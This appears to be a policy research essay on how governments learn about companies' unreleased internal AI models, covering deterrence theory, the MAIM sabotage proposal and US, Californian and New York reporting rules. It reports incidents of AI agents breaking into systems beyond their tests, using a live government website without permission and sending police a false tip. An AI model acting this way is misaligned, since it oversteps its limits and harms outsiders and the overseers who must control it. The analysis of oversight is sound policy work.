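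Briefing both leaders would restore the deal, but A may not want B to know. Meirowitz and Sartori show in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* that states can gain from keeping each other uncertain about their military strength, even though this creates a risk of war. B also has to believe what it hears. It might take A's insistence on 0.65 as a sign that A has good grounds, but A would have an incentive to insist on 0.65 even without them if it thought B might give in.

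The company's boast leads to the same deadlock, but A does worse if they fight. It would get only 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 it could have had by settling. A's leader feels just as confident as one who has learned of a real breakthrough. An honest secret briefing would help in this case, because it would lower the minimum A would accept to 0.4 and make a deal possible again.

A leader may act on a company's boast even while doubting it. Suppose A can make one final demand of B. B knows whether the company's claim is true, and A's leader thinks it is true with probability *q*. B will accept a demand of 0.6 either way, but will accept 0.85 only if the claim is true. If it is false, the larger demand leads to war, and A gets 0.4 on average. The larger demand is better for A if 0.85*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) > 0.6, which means *q* > 4/9. So a leader who thinks the claim is slightly more likely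 to be false than true would still make the larger demand, accepting a better-than-even chance of war.

These results depend heavily on how much each side would lose by fighting. If each lost 0.15 instead of 0.1, a deal would exist even when only A knew about the model, since A's minimum would be 0.60 and B's maximum 0.65. Nuclear powers would lose far more in a full-scale war than almost any dispute between them is worth, so an outdated estimate of AI is unlikely to cause one in this way. Cyberattacks, sabotage and trade restrictions involve much smaller losses, so a smaller disagreement is enough to set them off. The main danger is probably that one of these smaller conflicts escalates.

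### Mistakes a leader could make

Analysts mistake a ten-month lead for a four-month one when they compare a rival's best model with their own country's publicly released models. A leader who believes the race is that close may concede too much in negotiations or decide that there is no time for safety rules.

Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the January 2025 release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised them, according to a report Jason Ross Arnold cites in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Officials who compared R1 only with released American models could have misjudged China's progress. They would have overestimated it if American companies had stronger internal models, and underestimated it if DeepSeek did. They needed to know about unreleased models in both countries, and in principle they could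 more easily ask about the American ones.

A leader who misjudges the country's AI capabilities may hold back threats it could carry out, give in to threats it could withstand, or make threats it can't back up. Suppose a company's internal model has found and helped repair the worst flaws in the country's power grid. A leader who doesn't know this may give in to a rival's threat against the grid. Another leader might hear a company boast about its model's hacking skills and threaten to answer a rival's cyberattacks in kind, even though the armed forces have no access to the model and no way into the rival's networks.

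A state that can back up a threat may still find it hard to show that it can. Fearon notes that states make their claims believable by doing something costly, such as building weapons or mobilising troops. But to prove that it can exploit an unknown software flaw, a state usually has to reveal the flaw, which its rival can then repair. Japan faced much the same problem with Russia in 1904.

A leader with an outdated picture may issue a sincere denial that a rival does not believe. Suppose a rival's security service traces a break-in to an American company. The president asks the intelligence agencies, which know nothing about it, and truthfully denies any knowledge of it. In Fearon's model, a statement has no effect if making it involves no risk or sacrifice, because the rival knows that a guilty state would say the same thing. Slantchev adds in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong state may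 pretend to be weak so that it can surprise its opponent if war comes. So even if the president plays down American capabilities, the rival cannot infer that the United States has no AI model capable of the break-in. If the rival also sees the American government as more coordinated than it is, as Jervis would predict, it will find the president's ignorance especially hard to believe.

Everyone involved in such a denial, including the company, could believe it. OpenAI may have taken weeks to discover that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal. If the agent had instead broken into a rival government's system, and that government had complained during those weeks, American officials could have checked with OpenAI and still given a false answer in good faith.

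Jost (2025) argues in *Lost in Transmission* that bureaucracies sometimes send foreign governments signals that differ from what the leader meant, and that this problem is worse where leaders and officials share information poorly. Different offices may describe the same AI finding with different degrees of alarm, as American agencies seemed to do over the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026.

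Suppose two leaders agree that no developer in either country will let AI systems carry out AI research without human supervision. Arms control already carries the risk that a state will later see an advantage in cheating. But here, even a leader who fully intends to keep the promise may break it, because the leader cannot check what the country's own developers are doing.

A company can move towards unsupervised AI research in small steps, none of which looks like a breach to its managers. Claude's share of Anthropic's research jumped during 2026, which shows how fast this can change. To keep a promise to a rival that AI research will be supervised, a leader would need comparable figures from every developer and an agreed definition of "supervision". If the rival's spies discovered a breach first, the rival would probably see it as bad faith.

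### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI would make these gaps in a leader's knowledge more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any project that looked like an aggressive bid for dominance, because a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate all the others. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres.

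The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because the victim would strike back. But under MAIM, the saboteur acts before the rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research and development, as one clear activity to deter.

Fearon's work helps to explain why a rival might prefer sabotage to waiting. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 this year and will be 0.75 from next year onwards. A may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that. In Fearon's model, B prefers to attack now if

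δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances this year and later, c is B's cost of fighting, and δ is the weight that both states give each year relative to the year before. If δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.175 and the right side is c/100. B therefore attacks unless fighting would cost it more than 17.5 times what the whole prize is worth in a single year. B does not have to expect an attack from A. It only has to dislike the terms that a stronger A will demand.

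The model is crude, since it assumes that one war settles everything for good and that A makes all the demands, but it shows why timing matters. An internal AI model gives an earlier sign of a shift in power than a public product does. If B's spies can see the internal model and A's leader cannot, B may act on a shift that A's leader doesn't know is under way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, considers the inability to make binding promises the larger source of danger. It also argues that outsiders find capabilities harder to judge when developers keep their best models internal for longer.

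#### What the strategy requires a government to know at home

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss how states could watch their rivals. But their strategy also requires a government to know a good deal about its own companies.

A rival may threaten a government with sabotage if one of its companies hands its research over to AI, but the company's managers decide whether to do so. A president who does not know that a company is about to take this step cannot stop it and will not see the sabotage coming. The president also needs to know how advanced domestic companies are to judge whether a foreign project is a bid for dominance. With an outdated picture of those companies, the president could mistake an ordinary effort to catch up for an attempt to pull ahead.

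Hendrycks and Khoja say that if other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can warn a state that it has crossed a line. But the sabotaged company receives this warning first, and may not recognise it. Covert sabotage of a training run could look like a hardware fault, which a company might keep to itself. Even OpenAI, which had all the logs, was slow to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. If the company misses the warning, the leader never gets it, and the rival may escalate because it believes the leader has ignored it.

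Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that states will eventually verify each other's restraint, for example through AI-assisted inspections of data centres. A government that agreed to this would want to know beforehand what the inspectors would find.

#### The critics

Arnold objects that states cannot observe each other well enough. A government might sabotage a harmless project after seeing a rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or it might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips and does not show up in satellite images. Progress could also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and many separate companies would be hard to watch at once. Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, so monitoring might raise tensions.

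He also describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Rational opponents may not fall into such a spiral, and Fearon cites an argument by Powell that they would not. But Arnold's concern about poor observation does not depend on the spiral, since a single false alarm could lead to sabotage.

Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, that a state defying the threat would lose at most its AI programme, which it would also lose by giving in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other quiet means, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

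Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints apply to any race for superintelligence, and that MAIM would at least give states agreed steps, communication and eventually verification. They concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could plausibly drive states to escalate too early or by mistake. They answer the RAND objection by arguing that threats can still be useful against a determined rival, because protecting a project from sabotage takes resources away from research.

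I find their first reply fair as far as it goes, but it does not help with ignorance at home.

Any leader in such a race, with or without MAIM, has to know how close domestic companies are to the line. How quickly they need to know depends on how long intelligence recursion would take, which is disputed. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the critic David Abecassis argues that it could take days or weeks, while they say that most projections put it at months to years. A leader who hears about an internal model six weeks late may still have time to act if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, but if Abecassis is right, even a government tester who is two weeks behind would be too late.

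### What real crises show

In July 1914, Russian officials sincerely warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. Fearon recounts that German leaders gave the warnings little weight because they expected Russia to bluff. The German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". This supports the claim that rivals disbelieve sincere statements, but the parallel is only partial because Russia's leaders knew their own intentions.

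In other cases, a government had information that did not reach its leader. *Why Study National Security Institutions?*, the opening chapter of Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War*, describes Chinese diplomats who privately questioned how serious the Soviet threat was while Mao's China lashed out at the Soviet Union. It also describes Pakistani diplomats who knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate an incursion into Kashmir. In both cases, institutions kept the leader from hearing this, but the missing information was about foreigners, not the leader's own weapons.

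The atomic bomb is a closer example. Soviet intelligence had sources inside the Manhattan Project by 1944, so for about two weeks in April 1945 a foreign government probably knew more about the American bomb than President Truman did. This is the situation that Davis calls unusual. It caused no crisis, partly because the two countries were still allies and Truman soon got his briefing.

Neither the Hugging Face breach nor the Medicare one turned into a military confrontation. The victims were a private company and an allied government.

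Another episode that year involved governments more directly, but it was mainly a dispute over access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that on 12 June the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. The order shows that a government can act drastically over a domestic company's model after its release, but Washington was not using the model to threaten a rival.

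The evidence that an outdated picture of domestic AI could cause deterrence to fail comes mostly from theory and partial historical parallels. A real case might be hard to recognise, because historians would need to know what each leader believed at the time and what the company's unreleased model could do. Governments and companies tend to keep these records secret.

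## What does the US federal government learn about internal models?

A leader can correct an outdated picture of domestic AI only if the information has reached someone in the government. From October 2023 to January 2025, an executive order provided for mandatory reports to the federal government on powerful models that companies were still training. The other federal channels are voluntary. Most are used when a company prepares to release a model or when a model misbehaves, so a model that behaves well and never leaves the company may not be reported through any of them.

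### The reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, Section 4.2 instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports on "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control.

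The duty applied to any company developing such a model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one, whether or not the model was released. Until Commerce set more precise conditions, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The order also required anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the 10^26-operation threshold for reporting a model. Commerce would therefore have had two chances to notice a new model, one when the developer planned the training run and another when somebody assembled enough machines to carry it out.

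Developers had to keep the government informed "on an ongoing basis" about three matters:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected those
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour and weaknesses

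Until the government issued guidance on testing, the last item had to include any tests the company had run of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence events, or copy itself.

Section 4.2 set no penalty, but under the Defense Production Act a person who wilfully withholds required information can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a frontier company, but the possibility of prison might matter more to the manager who signed the report.

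Officials would have learned from these reports that a model existed, or soon would, and what the developer's own tests had found. They would have learned much less about internal use. The order did not require developers to report how many employees worked with a model, which permissions it had, or how much of the company's research it did. It also did not give officials a chance to try the model. Earlier test results would not have revealed an ability that the developer discovered only after months of using the model.

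In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required the reports every quarter. Companies would have told the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to carry out within six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. A company that changed its plans just after one report could have waited almost three months to say so. But if a company planned a run well in advance, the bureau would have heard about the model before anyone had used it.

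Commerce had not finalized the rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's order the same day (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

### Testing by agreement

Government testing continued after the repeal. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to work with the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Commerce announced at the same time that it had renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to fit the Trump administration's policies.

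The agreements are voluntary. A Commerce spokesperson described those with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding, and Axios mentions no penalty for a company that withholds a model. Meta, which also builds frontier models, was not among the five companies.

Under Biden's order, Commerce would have received companies' descriptions of their own tests, whereas CAISI can run tests itself and check what the companies say.

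Commerce says that CAISI will carry out "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research", and Axios says the agreements let the government evaluate models before their public release. If "deployment" means public release, a model that the company intends to keep for itself has no pre-deployment stage. CAISI could still study it as "targeted research", but only if the company told CAISI about the model and agreed to share it.

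The federal government can get access to a model before it is announced, as it did with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was preparing to give that model to outside partners, so this is weak evidence about whether the government gets access to models that no outsider will use.

### The order of 2 June 2026

A month after the new CAISI agreements, Trump issued an order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a review process. They had to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

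The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. A developer can also let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". It can work with the government to choose those partners, which receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

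Only the option to ask whether a model is covered clearly extends to internal models. A developer can ask while it is still training a model, even if it has no plans to launch it. The official who receives the question learns at least that the model exists. If the NSA then makes a determination, the government also learns roughly how dangerous the model's cyber capabilities are. But the threshold concerns only those capabilities, so a model that could do most of a company's AI research, or help design a pathogen, might fall below it.

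It is not entirely clear who would run the test. The order leaves the decision to the NSA's director, but the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a process "against which industry may assess their models". If companies can run the test themselves, a company whose model scores just below the threshold may see no reason to contact the government.

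Access to the model works differently, because the 30 days are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners. That release may come well before the public one, which gives the government earlier access. But if a company has no plan to release a model, there is no date to count back from. The order doesn't prevent the company from offering access anyway, but the framework sets no point at which it would do so.

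Mythos Preview shows why the length of the window matters. The model was internal for six weeks before Anthropic announced access for partners on 7 April. If the framework had existed then, a 30-day window could have opened on 8 March, twelve days after internal use began.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but turned it down hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. A 14-day window for Mythos Preview would have opened on 24 March, four weeks into internal use. A 90-day window would have opened on 7 January, before Anthropic's staff had general access to the model. If the internal period is longer, a 30-day window covers only the end of it, and would have missed at least five months of GPT-4's.

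The order sets no penalty for a developer that ignores all these options. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This clause does not mention reports, so it would not by itself prevent an agency from demanding them under some other law, but the order does not require them either. The White House presents the cooperative approach as an improvement on Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

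### The framework of August 2026

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended or heard about the administration's meetings with companies.

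Several sources told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework*, that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They added that there was no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

Because "state-of-the-art" is not defined, it is unclear which internal models qualify. If models are compared only with released models, almost every new frontier model that a leading company uses internally would qualify. If they are also compared with other companies' internal models, no company could tell on its own whether its model qualified, because it would not know what its competitors had. The classified benchmark might settle this for cyber capabilities, but the NSA shares its threshold with developers only "as appropriate".

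The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion matters little after release, since officials can download the model themselves. Before release, however, they can see no more of an open model than of a closed one, and the reported definition seems to leave it out.

During the 30-day review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have only limited access. Axios does not specify whose employees. If the limit applies to government staff, fewer officials can learn about the model first-hand. If it applies to the developer's staff, a company whose engineers rely on a new model every day would have to give up much of that use for a month. It would then have a strong reason to delay the review until its next model was ready, or not to volunteer at all.

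Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions. This makes sense for a review meant to protect the public, because a developer may still change an early version a lot, so tests might have to be repeated, and the final version is the one criminals will try to misuse. But a government that wants to know what its companies can already do would want to see early versions, because staff may have worked with a model for months by the time it is nearly ready for release. A pure research model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach, would never reach that stage.

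The government can also put informal pressure on a company, but only over models it knows exist. In June, for example, it asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of incidents, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on the list.

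The accord asks companies for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

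Companies that keep these promises will produce much of the information a government would want about internal models. Monitoring during training covers a model long before release, and the accord specifically mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. But the reports go to the board, and neither Mascellino's summary nor the one in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a commitment to share them with the government. The signatories declare instead that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

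Breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", carries no legal penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes a vague reference to possible future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

The accord could still help the government indirectly. Once a board committee has a written report on an internal model, officials know that such a document probably exists and whom to ask for it. This partly solves the problem Kwon and Casper describe, that officials do not know what to request. But officials would still have to think of asking, and the company could refuse.

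### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Formally, this gives it a much more direct route to the president than a testing body inside the Commerce Department has.

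The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

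#### A demand for incident reports

The SI Force has made one clear demand of companies, about how they handle incidents. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility. They put Michael in charge of building a system for companies to alert the government early to breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has been concentrating on using existing law to get companies to behave responsibly.

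The demand came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and made it public in October, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

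On 16 October, the day after the task force's meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. NIST, the standards institute in the Commerce Department, contributed through CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. The ninth practice is "Notify Government".

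The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so gets around its operator's limits or oversight. An incident can happen while a company is developing, testing or using the agent, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition therefore includes internal models, even research models that the company will never release. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that could foreseeably have led to an incident but didn't.

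Incident reporting therefore covers a wider range of models than any other current federal channel, but the information it provides is much narrower. Officials can learn from a report about the visa applications that a model can find and use a live government website without permission, but not how good the model is at breaking codes or designing experiments. They would receive no reports about a very capable model that stayed within its limits.

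Even a company that reports everything it finds may report late, because it may be slow to discover an incident. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. OpenAI was also slow to discover its agents' break-ins.

Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate to report incidents. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show what engineers knew and when they knew it, which would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The task force seems to be aware of this problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's news blog, says that in mid-November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical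 incidents. If the post is right, the government made this change within a month of threatening companies that report late.

Neither the accord nor the SI Force requires companies to tell the government about their internal models themselves. According to both summaries, the accord keeps the information inside the company, and the task force's published guidance asks companies to report incidents voluntarily. Michael's system could require more once it is finished, but it is designed for reporting hacks and jailbreaks, so it is unlikely to collect regular reports on what companies' unreleased models can do.

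### One model, followed through every channel

To illustrate the differences, suppose that a developer decides in August to train a model called Heron. Training starts the following January and uses 3 × 10^26 operations. From 1 April, 300 engineers use Heron to write code and run AI experiments. On 20 June, an agent running on Heron gets out of a test and into another company's server. The developer discovers this on 5 July. On 31 August, after five months of internal use, the developer replaces Heron, which no outsider has used, with a better model.

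Suppose also that every channel is in force the whole time, including Biden's order and the rule Commerce proposed but never finalised, and that the developer does what each channel calls for but volunteers nothing more.

| Channel | What officials learn about Heron | When |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, with the proposed quarterly rule | The planned training run and its security; later, the developer's own test results | The run: about six months before internal use. Test results: a month or two after it begins |
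| CAISI testing agreement | Nothing, because the developer plans no release | Never |
| June 2026 order: question about coverage | Nothing, because the developer does not have to ask | Never |
| June 2026 order: access before release | Nothing, because there is no release date to count back from | Never |
| White House Accord | Nothing, because reports go to the board | Never |
| SI Force and the October guidance | The break-in on 20 June | Shortly after 5 July, about three months into internal use |

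Under Biden's order, the developer would have reported the planned run in its notice that autumn. Commerce would have known by the end of the year that a model above the threshold was coming, which is more than anyone would learn through the other channels before April. It would have learned about Heron's abilities later and less reliably, from tests that the developer chose and ran. It would not have learned about the break-in through this channel, because the order required no incident reports, and it would not have known how much of the developer's research Heron was doing.

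The order's threshold could also miss capable models made by distillation. If the developer had distilled Heron into a smaller model using 10^25 operations, and only those operations counted, the smaller model would have fallen below the threshold, even if it was nearly as good as Heron at breaking into networks.

The rows for CAISI and the June order would be different if the developer were more forthcoming. It could invite CAISI to test Heron in April, and the testers might then know more about some of Heron's abilities than most of the developer's own staff. Or it could ask during training whether Heron was likely to be covered by the order, and the NSA would then know about the model before internal use began. The government could learn more through these channels than through any other, but how much it learns depends entirely on the developer.

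A cancelled launch would give a different result. If the developer had planned to give Heron to trusted partners on 15 September, the government's 30-day window would have opened on 16 August. Officials would have had access for about two weeks before the developer cancelled the launch and replaced the model. Their access would have begun four and a half months after the engineers'.

The SI Force would receive the report in July, but mainly because Heron had misbehaved. The report would describe what the agent did to the other company's server and perhaps which model the agent was running on. Officials might reasonably infer that Heron was good at breaking into computers. They would still have to ask what else it could do, with less than two months left before its successor replaced it.

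If the agent had stayed inside its test, or if the developer had never looked through the logs, there would have been no report in July. Officials would then have learned nothing about Heron through the current federal channels during the five months that 300 people were working with it. An employee or an executive visiting Washington might still have told them about it, but neither would have had a federal duty to do so.

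## What must companies report under Californian, New York, European, British and Chinese rules?

No federal law currently requires American companies to tell the government what their unreleased models can do. But California has required large developers to report on some risks from internal use since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only by their developer's staff. Britain relies on companies to give access voluntarily, and China's filing rules apply to services offered to the public. California emergency officials or EU officials may therefore learn about an American model before the president does.

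### California's quarterly summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's repealed order. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

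California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must send these summaries every three months unless they specify another "reasonable schedule" in writing, which they can do without the office's agreement.

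The company also has a good deal of control over what there is to summarise. It must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing risks from internal use, but it decides what would prompt an assessment and how thorough the assessment should be.

The revenue threshold exempts some companies that a government would very much want to hear from. If a start-up raised $5 billion from investors, trained one of the strongest models in the world and let only its own researchers use it, it would owe California no summaries, because investment is not revenue. That would change only after the start-up or an affiliate had earned enough money from something else.

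### Why a risk summary is not a capability report

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
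- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The likelihood of such an incident depends on what the model can do, who can use it and how well the safeguards work. Suppose a company estimates the risk by multiplying the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe without safeguards by the chance that the safeguards fail. For last year's model, it puts these at 1% and 10%, so the risk is 0.1%. For its new model, which it keeps on an isolated network, it puts them at 10% and 1%, so the risk is again 0.1%. An official who sees only the result can't tell that the new model is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe without safeguards. Companies may describe a risk as "low" instead of giving a percentage, which can hide the same difference.

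The definition also omits much of what a leader needs for a threat assessment. A model might do most of its developer's AI research, but the summary would have to cover this only if the company thought it could lead to one of the listed catastrophes. The law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a company does not have to assess what the NSA could do with its model, which may be the most important question for a president deciding whether to threaten a rival with a cyberattack.

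An official could still learn something from the summaries. If a company rated the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack "low" in March and "moderate" in June, the official would have good reason to contact the company. But the law does not require the company to hand over the test results behind the change.

### Incidents and whistleblowers in California

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

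Most of the break-ins of 2026 would probably not count as reportable incidents under California's SB 53. Losing control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law had not covered the OpenAI hack, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this gap a mistake. The federal guidance of October 2026 defines an incident much more broadly, but it is voluntary.

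SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents if they report concerns to the state attorney general or directly to a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law would not protect an engineer who only wanted to tell the federal government how capable a new model is.

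### Could California's summaries reach the president?

The Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports on internal use to personnel with a "specific need to know", and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. SB 53 lets the office or the attorney general send incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. That clause does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use.

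The statute's wording favours a narrower reading of the power to forward reports than that of Kwon and Casper, who do not distinguish between these kinds of report. The statute's omission may not amount to a ban, but an official who wanted to send a summary to the White House would need another legal basis, or would have to argue that "personnel" with a need to know can include people outside the office.

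Political hostility could be as large an obstacle. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Gavin Newsom, the Governor of California, proposed independent testing at every stage of development and accused Trump of leaving AI regulation to the companies. The federal government could also end the reports. KPMG, the consultancy, warns that EO 14365, a 2025 executive order on state AI laws, may lead to challenges to some of those laws. SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

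### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copy most of SB 53, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. Large developers will send the same kind of summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. A company will need this office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule.

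New York's summaries could be shared more widely than California's. The office may, at its discretion, forward them and incident reports to "other governmental entities". The Act does not name the federal government here, but the phrase is broad enough to include it. A president could therefore lawfully receive a New York summary if someone at the state's financial regulator recognised its importance and forwarded it.

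Developers will also have to report critical safety incidents faster, within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened. The definition of an incident is the same as California's, so the shorter deadline would not apply to a break-in that injures nobody.

Every two years, large developers must file a statement listing their offices, owners and three points of contact. The statement does not list their models. A company that operates a frontier model in New York without a current statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

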